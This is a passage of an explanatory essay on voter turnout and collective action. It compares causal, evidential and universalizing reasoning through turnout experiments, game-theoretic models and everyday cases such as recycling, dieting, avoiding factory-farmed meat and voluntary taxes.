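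The teams stayed the same for 20 rounds. In four of the seven sessions, the students began each round by estimating the chance that their own choice would decide it, and earned up to ten cents for accuracy. A student who cares only about her winnings should buy a token if she thinks that chance is above 18%.

The students' average estimate was 33%, but the true frequency was 15%. In one session it was only 5%, and they still estimated 29%. They learned from experience, though most kept overestimating. Their estimates only weakly influenced whether they bought a token. Of those who put their chance above 18%, 52% bought one, compared with 40% of those who put it lower.

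Some of that 40% may have been reasoning evidentially. At the true frequency, a token returns about 15 cents on average, which is less than it costs. Suppose a student knows as much about her nine teammates as she would from ten observations in the earlier Beta model. If she buys, she should expect about 0.8 more tokens from them than if she doesn't. Together with her own, those tokens return about 27 cents, so under EDT she should buy. Once she has the equivalent of more than about 42 observations, which could take as few as five rounds, her choice is too weak as evidence about her teammates to justify the cost.

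Purchases fell as the rounds went on, as this reasoning predicts. They would also have fallen if the students were only learning how rarely they decided a round, and some of the unexplained purchases may have been mistakes. The experiment shows that people overestimate their influence, but it can't show what else led them to buy.

Surveys about real elections are harder to interpret. Wikisum's *Opp* describes a 1998 German survey in which 63.8% of respondents said they could exert "strong" influence by voting and only 5.7% said they could exert none. But the question was about influence in politics, and a person can think she contributes to a result without thinking she alone decides it. The survey also took place after the election, when voters had a reason to think well of what they had done.

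Researchers can change people's beliefs about how close an election will be, then check public records to see who voted. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls that suggested either a close race or a lopsided one. The recipients changed their beliefs and overestimated the chance of a very close result, but these beliefs had no effect on turnout. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little effect. The researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

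Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found the opposite in a later experiment in seven states. They tested telephone messages about how many votes had decided a whole class of contests. Turnout was higher when the message gave a smaller number, and the effect was larger than that of an ordinary reminder to vote. Such a message was less likely than one about a particular race to change what people believed about that race apart from its closeness.

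The two results are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests that people calculate accurately. In the million-voter example, a selfish voter's ballot is worth only a fraction of a cent to her even when the candidates are evenly matched, so a close race shouldn't persuade her to vote. If closeness does raise turnout, voters are probably overestimating their influence or taking a close race as a sign that the election matters.

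### Can uncertainty about the electorate explain turnout?

The pivotal-voter model does better with more realistic assumptions about what voters know. Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, drops the binomial model's assumption that everyone knows how popular each candidate is. Turnout is then approximately

(benefit / cost) / (population × width of the 95% confidence interval)

The benefit is what a voter gains if her candidate wins, and the interval is the range that voters are 95% sure contains the leader's support. Suppose a city has 100,000 people and the interval runs from 57% to 62%. If the benefit is 2,500 times the cost of voting, turnout is 2,500 / (100,000 × 0.05), or 50%.

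In a country of five million, 50% turnout requires the benefit of winning to be 125,000 times the cost of voting. That is implausible for a purely selfish voter, but a little concern for others is enough. Myatt imagines a voter who believes that the better candidate would improve everyone's life by $250 a year for five years, a total of $6.25 billion. If she weights other people's benefits at one ten-thousandth of her own, the victory is worth $625,000 to her, or 125,000 times the $5 it costs her to vote.

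Myatt's voters also treat their own preferences as evidence of other people's. A supporter of the trailing candidate takes her preference as a sign that the candidate is more popular than others think. This makes a tie seem more likely to her than to a supporter of the leader, so she is more willing to vote. This is social projection, but only of preferences, because she doesn't treat her decision to vote as evidence that others will vote. Projection can therefore produce high turnout when combined with ordinary causal reasoning.

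Better information affects turnout differently in the two theories. In Myatt's basic case, turnout rises when voters have a more precise idea of the candidates' popularity. Under Grafstein's theory, a voter should be less likely to turn out if she has a precise forecast of how many of her group will vote, because her own choice then gives her little further evidence about what the group will do. A researcher could test this by giving voters one kind of information or the other.

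Existing data don't settle the question. Dowding reports that 28 of 33 studies found higher turnout in closer elections, but parties also campaign harder in those elections. Only seven of 13 studies found higher turnout in smaller electorates, where a single vote is more likely to decide the result. Under Grafstein's theory, turnout need not fall as the electorate grows, because a voter's group can grow with it. But Myatt could also argue that turnout need not fall, because bigger elections usually have more at stake.

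Voters may also judge their chance of being decisive by a rule of thumb instead of calculating a probability. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2026) shows that a large share of even a huge electorate can vote if people feel they have some chance of deciding any race that looks tied, however many others are voting. In the model, this high turnout occurs only in nearly tied elections, so the rule doesn't explain why people vote in safe states such as New Jersey.

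### Duty, habit and social pressure

Dowding reports that people surveyed about why they vote say they want to express support for a candidate, help that candidate win, or do what they ought to do. The evidence for duty, the main part of Riker and Ordeshook's D term, is strong. Rain reduces turnout only among people with a weak sense of civic duty, and the closeness of an election matters most to people who feel little obligation to vote. Many dutiful people apparently don't reconsider whether to vote each time the costs or the odds change.

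Expression explains some voting too, but it can't explain all of it. Dowding points out that voters get upset if they learn that nobody counted their ballots, even though they have already expressed themselves. Some also vote tactically for a candidate who isn't their favourite, which makes little sense if they only want to express a preference.

Voting is also habitual, although habit doesn't explain why a person votes the first time. In 2003 Jonathan Bendor, Daniel Diermeier and Michael Ting simulated voters who repeat what they did last time if they were satisfied with the result and are less likely to if they weren't. About half of them voted, however large the electorate was. Dowding objects that the model wrongly predicts that people who vote for a losing side will almost never vote next time.

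The clearest evidence that social pressure matters comes from an experiment by Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer before Michigan's primary election in August 2006. They sent four different letters, each to about 20,000 households, and compared turnout in those households with turnout in about 100,000 households that received nothing.

| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
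| Reminder of civic duty | 31.5% |
| Reminder, and a notice that researchers were studying who voted | 32.2% |
| Reminder, and the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Reminder, and the voting records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% |

The last two letters also promised an updated chart after the election, and the last one said the neighbours would see it. That letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the reminder alone. None of the letters made a vote more likely to be decisive. The neighbours' records gave people some information about how others behave, but the letter with only the household's own record gave none and still raised turnout by 4.8 points. Pressure can therefore get people to vote even if they infer nothing about similar voters.

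The experiment measured what gets people to vote when they might otherwise have stayed at home. It doesn't explain why 29.7% of people voted without a letter. Habitual voters may have different reasons, and some could be reasoning evidentially, which the effect of a letter about civic duty wouldn't reveal.

### How could an experiment separate evidential reasoning from duty?

One way to test this is to tell some supporters of a candidate that people like them usually make the same decision about voting as they do, and tell others that such people decide independently of them. The first message gives a follower of EDT more reason to vote than the second does, while someone who votes from duty has the same reason after either. The messages should not say how many similar people vote, because hearing that turnout is high can make voting seem expected or normal.

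Even so, hearing that "people like you decide as you do" might make a voter feel closer to her party, or suggest that her party is relying on her, as in Quattrone and Tversky's voter's-illusion experiment. A better design would also vary which similar people the message describes. Researchers could tell some New Jersey Democrats that their decisions closely match those of Democrats in Pennsylvania, a swing state, and tell others that their decisions closely match those of Democrats in a safe state like their own.

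Both messages would appeal to party loyalty, and neither would change the value of the New Jersey ballot. But only the first would give a follower of EDT much more reason to expect a Democratic president if she votes. If turnout rose more after the first message, duty alone couldn't easily explain the difference. Researchers would still have to check whether hearing about a swing state had simply made people more excited, which they could do with a third message that mentions Pennsylvania but says that Democrats there decide independently.

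If turnout is around 30%, the experiment would need roughly 33,000 people per message to detect a one-percentage-point difference in turnout between two messages. A null result would be hard to interpret unless the researchers confirmed that people had believed the messages.

### Is "if everyone thought like me" a rationalization?

A sceptic can accept that people say "If everyone thought like me, nobody would vote" but deny that the thought affects them. On this view, they vote from habit, loyalty or a wish to be good citizens, and give the argument when someone asks them to justify voting. The wording gives the sceptic some support, because it refers to "everyone" and not to the much smaller group whose choices might be linked to the speaker's. Few people also ask how much their own decision indicates about that group.

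People's explanations of why they vote may not accurately reflect what they believe. Brown Alumni Magazine's *Why Vote* (2007) suggests that most voters, if asked point-blank, would deny that their own vote could make a difference, yet may still implicitly link their decision to those of like-minded people. If so, the argument could influence voters who never state it carefully. But almost any pattern of voting is compatible with an unstated belief, so the claim needs evidence that behaviour changes when the link changes, which the New Jersey experiment could provide.

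Defenders can also reply that people can follow a policy without working through the reasoning behind it. Dowding proposes an evolutionary version of this reply, in which people treat their own acts as signs of what others will do because populations whose members do this have an advantage.

This reply explains how the argument could be good even if hardly anyone uses it, but it doesn't show that people vote because of it. If a voter would be just as willing to vote after learning that nobody else decides as she does, she isn't coordinating acausally in the strict sense, however sensible her policy is. The evolutionary story has a similar weakness, because a sense of duty might give a population the same advantage, and Dowding also uses evolution to explain duty.

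A more specific claim is that the benefits to a group shaped the rule its members now follow. If so, the rule should depend on what the group stands to gain. *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* offers some evidence of this from Texas referenda on alcohol sales, where a model in which voters follow the best rule for their group predicted turnout better than a simple model of expressive voting. But such voters may follow the rule because they think it is right, without treating their own choices as evidence about anyone else's.

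## How does asking "what if everyone did that?" differ?

A person who says "If everyone thought like me, nobody would vote" may be applying a moral test rather than drawing a conclusion about other voters. Under this test, called universalization, an act is wrong if everyone feeling free to do it would have bad results. The best-known related idea is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the instruction to act only on a principle that you could want everyone to follow.

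Universalization doesn't require a voter to believe that others will choose as she does. She may be certain that millions of people will vote whatever she does, but she still has a reason to vote because an election in which everyone stayed at home would be a disaster. Hofstadter's superrational players also looked for the best shared choice, but they did so because they expected one another to reach the same answer. Someone who votes only because of the moral test is following a rule rather than coordinating acausally in the strict sense.

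The test's answer can depend on its wording. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) point out that asking "What if everyone did that?" makes it seem wrong to become a dentist, because a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. They prefer to ask "What if everyone felt free to do that?" By this test, becoming a dentist is fine, since everyone already feels free to become one, and most people don't want to.

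### Four formal versions in one small game

Suppose four neighbours share a broken footbridge. Each secretly decides whether to pay $10 towards repairing it, with no refunds. If at least three pay, the bridge gets repaired, which is worth $20 to each of the four. If fewer pay, it stays broken.

A selfish follower of causal decision theory (CDT) pays only if she thinks it more likely than not that exactly two of the others will pay, because that is the only case in which her $10 gets her the bridge. If all four doubt this, nobody pays, even though each would be $10 better off if all four did.

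The economist John Harsanyi described a rule utilitarian as someone who follows whichever rule would produce the most total welfare if everyone followed it. If all four neighbours pay, they gain $80 and spend $40. If none do, they gain nothing, so a rule utilitarian among them pays. Three payments would be better still, but a rule for four people in the same position can't excuse just one of them. A rule under which each pays with a probability of 95% would raise the average net gain per person from $10 to $10.22.

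Harsanyi used voting to argue that rule utilitarians do better than act utilitarians, who judge each act by its own effects. The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* quotes an example from 1980 in which 1,000 people all favour a measure that passes only if every one of them votes. Harsanyi thought an act utilitarian would vote only if she was reasonably sure that all the others would. The post shows that she can be much less sure and still have reason to vote. If passing the measure adds 2,000 units of welfare and each vote takes away one, she should vote whenever the chance that the other 999 all vote is above 1 in 2,000.

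A commenter found a situation that still favours Harsanyi. If each act utilitarian votes with a probability of 99.24%, the chance that the other 999 all vote is exactly 1 in 2,000, so nobody has a reason to change. Almost everyone then votes, but the measure almost always fails. Rule utilitarians who all commit to voting avoid this.

Harsanyi's theory doesn't fit ordinary elections well, though. If everyone agreed on the better candidate, one vote would elect her, and the best rule would keep nearly everyone at home. Feddersen and Sandroni (2005), in *The Calculus of Ethical Voting*, therefore model two groups that disagree. Ethical voters in each group look for the rule that best serves their group's preferences, given how the other group behaves. They want their candidate to win but also want to keep the total cost of voting down. The best rule is a cut-off, such as "vote if it costs you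 less than $20."

As in Riker and Ordeshook's calculus, ethical voters get a satisfaction, D, from doing their duty. But here the duty depends on the election, and people who find voting a large burden may have a duty to stay at home. In the footbridge game, suppose the burden of paying is $4, $7, $10 and $18 for the four neighbours. With a cut-off of $10, the three neighbours with the smallest burdens pay, and the bridge is repaired.

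The model also predicts turnout. In Feddersen and Sandroni's worked example, nobody knows what share of each group is ethical. If 20% of the population supports one candidate and voting is fairly burdensome, her ethical supporters vote at twice the rate of her opponent's, but she wins only one time in four. Grillo (2020), in *Ethical Voting in Heterogenous Groups*, objects that in rule-utilitarian models of this kind, the strength of an individual's feelings about the candidates does not affect turnout, although in reality it does.

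The economist John Roemer's Kantian player asks, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" (Roemer, 2017, *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*). She doesn't need to care about anyone else's welfare. In the footbridge game, she prefers all four paying to none paying, because it leaves her $10 better off. If everyone plays the strategy that each would most like all of them to play, the result is a simple Kantian equilibrium. When all the players are in the same position, this is also the shared choice with the highest total, so Roemer's player and Harsanyi's act alike. For players who contribute different amounts, *Kantian Equilibrium* (Roemer, 2010) uses a more general definition, under which nobody would like everyone to raise or lower their contributions by the same percentage.

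Roemer proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is efficient in games where each player's effort always hurts the others, or always helps them. An arrangement is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose everyone who fishes in a lake fishes for the number of hours that each would most like all of them to fish. Now suppose some other arrangement were an improvement, and consider the person who fishes least under it. If the others cut their hours to match hers, she would do at least as well, because there would be more fish for her. But then they would all be fishing the same number of hours, and she would prefer that number to the original one. This contradicts the assumption that the original number was her favourite, so no such improvement exists.

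Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, describes this as a shift from individual to group agency, although each person still makes her own decision. The best plan for the four neighbours is for three to pay and one to sit out. If one of them has just lost her job, the other three might each see that she is the obvious person to excuse, and pay without discussing it. If nobody stands out, the safest plan is for all four to pay.

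A player can also universalize partially. In *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections*, Alger, Dierks and Laslier (2025) describe a voter who imagines that a share κ of the other voters do as she does. She is an ordinary self-interested voter if κ is 0 and universalizes fully if κ is 1. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, κ enters the calculation exactly as α does in Daley and Sadowski's model of projection. But α is the probability that the other player will match her, while κ is a moral weight that she can apply even when she knows what others will do. Two players could therefore make the same choice in every such game, one because of a belief and the other because of a moral principle.

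Alger and colleagues find that this kind of ethics often fails to justify voting in winner-take-all elections. Voters on both sides will make an effort only if the result is a tie. But in a tie, each voter imagines a few more people on her side turning out and winning outright with almost no extra effort, so neither side settles at that level of turnout. This model assumes that voters know exactly how much support each candidate has. Feddersen and Sandroni's model can also lack a stable answer when there is no uncertainty, but it has one when voters are unsure how many people on each side are ethical. Real voters are unsure about such things, so the negative result is probably less of a problem for real elections than it looks.

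### Do people judge acts this way?

Levine and colleagues tested universalization with threshold problems, in which an act does no harm if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main story, 20 people on holiday fish in the same lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John, one of the 20, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

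The researchers varied why the others would not use the hook. In one version, the others had no interest in catching more fish. In the second, they all wanted to catch more but had decided against using the hook because they were worried about the fish. Of about 600 participants, 76% found John's use of the hook acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everyone was.

Neither CDT nor evidential decision theory (EDT) explains this difference. John's hook does no damage in either version, and because he already knows what the others will do, his choice gives him no evidence about that. The versions differ only in what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook. The fish would survive in the first version and die out in the second.

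The researchers' model gives the probability that a person will find the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here n is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things would go if they all did. The act becomes less acceptable as the loss from U(0) to U(n) grows. The number τ sets how much this loss matters, and β sets how strict people are when there is no loss.

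In another experiment, all the others would have been interested in the hook but had committed to traditional fishing. When only a limited number of people could use the hook safely, 51% of participants found John's act acceptable, compared with 93% when any number could. The other fishers' norm was the same in both versions, so participants were not just copying it. They also cared about more than John's interests. When John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it, they judged him much as before, although he would lose nothing if the fish died.

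Most people didn't universalize consistently. In another experiment, each participant judged six versions with different numbers of interested people. Of these participants, 55% always found John's act acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to die.

Fairness could explain some of these results. The lake stays healthy only because the others hold back, and John benefits from their restraint. When the researchers asked why it was wrong to use the hook if everyone wanted to, 86% of participants accepted the explanation "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad," but 56% also accepted that it was unfair. The participants were judging somebody else, so the experiments don't show whether they would have given up the extra fish themselves.

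Children as young as four show a weaker version of the pattern. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to say this was okay if he was the only one who wanted a stone than if everyone else wanted one too but had decided to leave the path alone. But of the 180 children who judged both stories, 143 gave the same answer to each, while 26 changed their answers in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

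*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022) extends the research to jumping a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. Le Pargneux reports that, of several questions about consequences, the best predictor of participants' disapproval was how bad they thought things would be if people could always jump the queue in that way. This is only a correlation, and people who already disapprove of queue-jumping may imagine worse consequences. Le Pargneux says it is an open question how much such reasoning varies between cultures.

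### When do the three ways of reasoning disagree?

The footbridge game shows where universalization, EDT and CDT differ. The table gives a neighbour's choice under each, along with her expected gain from each option. She cares only about her own money, except when she universalizes.

| What she knows about the other three | CDT | EDT | Universalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them will pay | Keep ($0, against −$10 for paying) | Keep ($0, against −$10) | Pay |
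| They are like her, but she has no other information | Keep ($5, against $0) | Pay ($4, against $2 for keeping) | Pay |
| Each tosses a coin to decide | Keep ($2.50, against $0) | Keep ($2.50, against $0) | Pay |

In the middle row, she starts out thinking that every rate of payment among people like her is equally likely. Under CDT, she gives a one-in-four chance to each possible number of other payers, from zero to three. If she keeps her money, she gets a free bridge only if all three others pay, which is worth $5 on average. If she pays, she gets the bridge if at least two others pay. That has an even chance of happening, so on average she only gets her $10 back.

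Under EDT, her own choice counts as one observation of how people like her behave. Given that she pays, the chance that at least two others pay is 70%, so she expects to gain $14 − $10 = $4. Given that she keeps her money, the chance that all three others pay is 10%, so she expects to gain $2.

If she cared about her neighbours as much as herself, paying would also be rational under CDT in the last two rows, because her $10 has at least a one-in-four chance of producing a bridge worth $80 to the group. Among unselfish people, then, CDT and universalization differ only in the first row, where paying helps no one.

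*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* presents EDT as a middle way between what it calls the idealistic and pragmatic approaches. An idealist works out what everyone should do and then does her part, whatever others actually do. A pragmatist follows CDT and takes what others do as given. A follower of EDT considers what would happen if others acted as she does, but only to the extent that they are similar to her. In the table, she agrees with the idealist in the middle row and with the pragmatist in the other two.

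This middle position depends on what she knows. If she had enough data on similar people, her own choice would give her no further evidence about what others would do, and she would keep her money, while someone who asks "what if everyone did that?" would still pay.

The same difference matters for the prisoner's dilemma experiments. A player who universalizes strictly should cooperate whether or not she knows the other player's move. But almost nobody in Shafir and Tversky's study cooperated after learning that the other player had defected, so strict universalization can explain very little of the cooperation in that study. It could explain more in the 2026 replication, where cooperation after a known defection was more common.

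### Does universalization recommend pointless sacrifice?

In the first row of the table, the neighbour who universalizes wastes $10 and nobody gets a bridge. Critics of the idealistic approach have cases like this in mind when they say it recommends pointless acts.

One reply is that she has chosen the wrong rule. Instead of "pay," she could universalize "pay if at least two of the others will," which excuses her when nobody else is paying. But if all four neighbours adopt this rule and each expects the others to keep their money, nobody pays, even though they have all followed the rule. To get the bridge, they also have to trust one another to pay.

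Roemer thinks it is rational to ask the Kantian question only when experience or culture gives people reason to trust that others will do the same. In a truly one-shot game, where they have no such reason, he thinks the rational choice is to defect. He also describes "conditional Kantians," who do their part once a large enough fraction of other people are doing theirs. They avoid most pointless sacrifices, but their test, unlike Kant's, depends on what other people do.

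Feddersen and Sandroni build a similar reply into their model. Their ethical voters rank rules by what would happen given that some people won't comply, not by what would happen if everyone complied. Suppose two of the four neighbours will never pay. A rule telling everyone to pay would produce two payments and no bridge, so the ethical neighbours prefer the rule that nobody pays. If only one neighbour refuses, the other three should pay.

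A person who universalizes can also do some good and still be exploited. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, study a game in which two players each choose how much to give to a public good. Suppose each unit is worth $1 to each player, and giving x units costs the giver x²/2 dollars. A selfish player gives one unit whatever the other does. Two selfish players earn $1.50 each, while two players who universalize, called Kantians, give two units each and earn $2 each. When a Kantian meets a selfish player, the Kantian gives about 1.62 units and earns $1.31, while the selfish player earns $2.12.

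Sloev and Lianos show that the Kantian can avoid this if she applies her test only to what people give beyond the selfish amount of one unit. The selfish player gives nothing extra, so when the Kantian imagines both players doubling or tripling their extra contributions, only she gives more. That isn't worth it to her, so she gives one unit and both earn $1.50. Two Kantians can still earn $2 each, but a Kantian has to know which kind of player she is facing.

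These replies make universalization more sensible but worse at explaining why people vote in safe states. In Feddersen and Sandroni's model, turnout falls towards zero as one side's majority becomes overwhelming, because the best rule then requires few people to vote. A voter who simply asks "What if everyone stayed at home?" gets the same answer however lopsided the race is.

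## Which other everyday habits fit the pattern, and which do not?

People ask "What if everyone did that?" about more than elections. Jermyn (2022), in *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, argued that recycling, dieting and honesty are acausal coordination too. (Jermyn had previously thought that AI systems might one day coordinate this way, but wouldn't learn it from watching people.) The argument for recycling follows the same steps as the one for voting. One person's recycling makes almost no difference, but her decision is linked to those of many people who reason as she does, and together they make a real difference.

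A habit fits the pattern only if other people actually decide on similar grounds and that reasoning affects what they do. The habit also must not depend on an ordinary causal route, such as reputation.

### Recycling and carbon footprints

Recycling seems to pass the first test, since recycling a bottle is the same small nuisance for millions of people. But they may act alike only because the council gave them all a bin, or because their parents recycled.

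How much a person cares about others also matters. Suppose that cutting a tonne of carbon emissions costs her $50 and does $100 of good, spread evenly over everyone on earth. If she cares about everyone equally, she makes the cut under causal decision theory (CDT), and considering a cohort doesn't change her choice because it multiplies the costs and benefits by the same number.

If she is purely selfish, making the cut benefits her only if about four billion people decide as she does. When *n* people out of *N* make the cut, each person in the world gains *n* × $100 / *N*, which exceeds her $50 only if *n* is more than half of *N*.

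Most people are somewhere in between. If she gives a stranger's interests a tenth of the weight of her own, one cut is worth about $10 to her but costs her $50, so under causal decision theory (CDT) she doesn't make it. But if her cutting is evidence that nine other people will cut too, the ten cuts are worth $100 to her. That is more than her own $50 cost plus the $45 that the others' costs count for, so under evidential decision theory (EDT) she makes the cut. The similarity argument could matter a great deal to mildly altruistic people, if they use it.

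Philosophers have also defended personal emissions cuts without appealing to the choices of similar people. McKinnon argues in *Climate Change* that despair about whether such cuts make a difference rests on unsound judgements.

### Signalling, virtues and traditions

A commenter on Jermyn's post objected that these habits have indirect causal effects. Turnout figures are public, for example, so people who vote today show future voters that others take elections seriously. Jermyn replied that one vote hardly changes the figure and that nobody sends such a signal by recycling. Jermyn had no idea how much the town recycled or how many close friends offset the carbon from their flights.

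The reply works better for offsets, which people buy in private, than for a recycling bin that stands on the pavement every week. The Michigan letters also support the objection, because turnout rose most when people expected their neighbours to see their voting records. Researchers could compare streets where each house puts out its own bin with blocks of flats that have a shared chute. If people recycle much less when nobody can see them, reputation is probably a large part of why they recycle.

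People can also influence each other without making an agreement. Another commenter gave the example of senators who vote for a company's interests because such companies reliably pay former senators well for speeches. Nobody has to offer a bribe, but this is still ordinary causal reasoning because the senators vote that way to get a future reward.

Jermyn extends the argument to honesty and honour, arguing that one person's choice to be honest correlates with other people's. *Acausal Trade*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes a related ethical theory by Gary Drescher, in which similar agents infer from their own cooperation that others will probably cooperate too.

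A shopkeeper who gives the right change has a causal reason to do so, because customers come back. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street has no reputation to protect. She might return it because she expects people like her to do the same with hers, or because she wants to be honest. If she would still return it in a town where she knew that everyone else kept the wallets they found, her honesty doesn't depend on what it indicates about others.

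Jermyn also describes honouring the dead and respecting older generations as coordination between people who live at different times. A generation that looks after its parents might take this as evidence that its own children will do the same. But those children usually learn by watching their parents. For the acausal explanation to hold, people would have to keep up a tradition even when no younger person could learn from their example.

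### Dieting and personal rules

A dieter coordinates with her later selves. Jermyn suggests that people feel bad after breaking a diet because the lapse is a sign that they will break it again. The dieting example comes from *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT*, an online essay about timeless decision theory, an early form of logical decision theory (LDT). The essay's writer used to buy garlic knots on the way home from class. One day the writer asked whether the full benefit of never having eaten the knots would be worth giving them all up, decided that it would, and walked past the shop.

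The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed a similar account of willpower. He argued that people discount the future hyperbolically, which means a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and then loses it more slowly. A small pleasure can therefore seem better than a larger, later benefit when it is close at hand. A personal rule counters this by making each choice a test case for every similar choice.

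Suppose a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A/(1 + D) now. Eating the knots is worth 6 tonight. Skipping them is worth 10 tomorrow, which is worth 5 now, so the dieter eats. If she instead treats tonight's choice as deciding all seven evenings starting tonight, eating is worth 15.6 in total and skipping is worth 17.2, so she skips.

Skipping tonight can be the better choice even if she isn't certain she will repeat it. Over the seven evenings, skipping tonight is better if it makes her at least 39 percentage points more likely to skip on each of the other six. Over 30 evenings, 14 points are enough.

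A personal rule helps a dieter because it stops her from treating tonight as an exception. Commenters on the essay objected that she needs no special decision theory, because she only has to notice that she is following a strategy of overeating every day. One of them calculated that a 180-calorie doughnut every working day could add 13 pounds in a year. But a dieter can know this and still overeat "just for tonight."

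Dieting is only partly acausal, though. If she skips the knots tonight, she will remember it tomorrow and have more confidence in her rule, and walking past the shop may become a habit. A follower of CDT would count these effects of her choice. The link between tonight's choice and her later ones would be purely acausal only if tonight's choice did not affect her memory, habits or appetite, which is not the case for real dieters.

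The essay also can't show that the method works for most people. Its writer reports having extraordinary willpower and already liking rules, and admits that similar diets almost never succeed. The writer had been using the method before learning about the theory.

### Refusing factory-farmed meat

Some people refuse factory-farmed meat because of what would happen if everyone refused it. Farms adjust production in large steps, so one person's choice, like one vote, usually changes nothing but occasionally changes a lot.

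In *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, Chignell (2020) imagines a fast-food chain that orders a million chickens a month, enough for 20 million sandwiches. If it sells fewer than 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens the next month, and another 5,000 fewer for every further 100,000 sandwiches unsold.

Philosophers such as Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan argue for giving up meat based on its expected effect. A customer who doesn't know how close sales are to a threshold can assume a 1 in 100,000 chance that skipping her chicken sandwich triggers a cut of 5,000 chickens. On average she spares a twentieth of a chicken, the amount in the sandwich.

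Critics, including Mark Budolfson and Julia Nefsky, reply that this average can be misleading. Chignell's chain has sold between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches every month for ten years, so it will almost certainly throw away or donate the one she doesn't buy. Its suppliers and their farmers may absorb small changes too. She is in much the same position as a voter in a safe state.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, answer with evidence about real markets. They cite an estimate that implies farms would raise about 760,000 more chickens if Americans bought a million more. The effects of the individual purchases must add up to that total, so they average 0.76 of a chicken each. A shopper should expect her own purchase to have a far smaller effect only if she has reason to think it is unusual, and she rarely does.

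Even in Chignell's example, they calculate that buying 20 sandwiches leads to an average of more than 0.08 extra chickens. That implies at least a 1 in 1.25 million chance that any one sandwich makes the difference. They accept that a hundred years of steady sales would make the example more convincing.

If they are right, most shoppers who care enough about chickens have a causal reason not to buy chicken, and the similarity argument matters mainly when sales are too far above the next threshold for one customer to make a difference. Suppose the chain would otherwise sell 19.95 million sandwiches, and it orders 5,000 fewer chickens if sales fall below 19.9 million. If 60,000 like-minded customers each skip one sandwich, the order falls by one chicken for every 12 sandwiches skipped, but if only 40,000 do, it stays the same.

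Chignell makes a more cautious suggestion about a customer called Hope, who already has other moral reasons to avoid meat but gets discouraged when she thinks she makes no difference. She might find it encouraging to think that her abstaining is strong evidence that many other people will abstain too, now or in the future. Chignell doubts that anyone has enough evidence to believe or reject this, but argues that she might be justified in taking it on faith to keep up her resolve.

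This could help Hope stick to her decision, but it doesn't show that she has a cohort. To apply EDT, she needs a probability that others will abstain, and faith she adopts for encouragement doesn't give her one. Her motive also has to be concern for the animals. Unlike a selfish voter whose candidate wins, a selfish diner gains little when a chain orders fewer chickens, however many people decide as she does.

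### Why does almost nobody pay extra tax?

Jermyn contrasts these habits with voluntarily paying extra tax, which almost nobody does, even though many people say they would support higher taxes on themselves. If everyone chose to pay extra, the government could improve services or pay down its debt. Jermyn guesses that someone who considers paying can't tell herself that many people like her pay too, so she has no cohort to coordinate with.

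*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* makes a similar point about small political minorities. If members vote for reasons peculiar to their group, one member's choice is little evidence of what anyone outside it will do.

But a person's choice can be informative even if few people pay. In the earlier Beta model, her choice changes the rate she expects among others by 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), which depends on how much she knows about them, not on how many of them pay. Suppose a million people favour higher taxes, she expects one in 10,000 of them to pay extra, and *a* + *b* is 1,000. She should then expect about 1,100 others to pay if she pays, and about 100 if she doesn't. The difference would be the same if she expected 60% of them to pay.

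Costs and benefits don't fully explain the contrast either. The table assumes that the government turns $1,000 of tax into services worth $1,500. For voting, it uses the even race among a million people and the average benefit per vote from a cohort of about 34,000.

| Act | Cost to her | Benefit to everyone | Share of people who must act together if she is selfish | Others who must act with her if she gives strangers a tenth of her own weight |
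|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | $30 | about $890 | 3.4% | none |
| Cut a tonne of carbon | $50 | $100 | 50% | 9 |
| Pay extra tax | $1,000 | $1,500 | 67% | 18 |

For a selfish person, paying extra tax is a much worse bargain than voting. But a mildly altruistic follower of EDT should pay if her paying is evidence that at least 18 more people will pay, and in the example it is evidence that about 1,000 more will. She would have good reason to keep her money only if she knew far more about the others, with *a* + *b* above about 55,000. So if many mildly altruistic people reasoned evidentially and knew as little as she does, we should see more voluntary tax payments than we do.

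Commenters offered simpler explanations. One wrote that "Voting is normal, paying extra taxes isn't." Another argued that a government that issues its own currency doesn't base its spending on its tax receipts, and that some American states must return a surplus to taxpayers. Massachusetts did so in 2022, so a volunteer's extra payment there would have been refunded to the public. Someone partly agreed but replied that governments would probably spend more if their tax receipts unexpectedly doubled.

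A third commenter noted that voting gives like-minded people more power over those who disagree with them, whereas extra tax goes into a budget that everyone shares. Someone who wants to support a particular cause can donate to it directly. A person can also consistently support a higher tax while refusing to pay it voluntarily, because a law makes everyone else pay too.

### Does the explanation predict anything?

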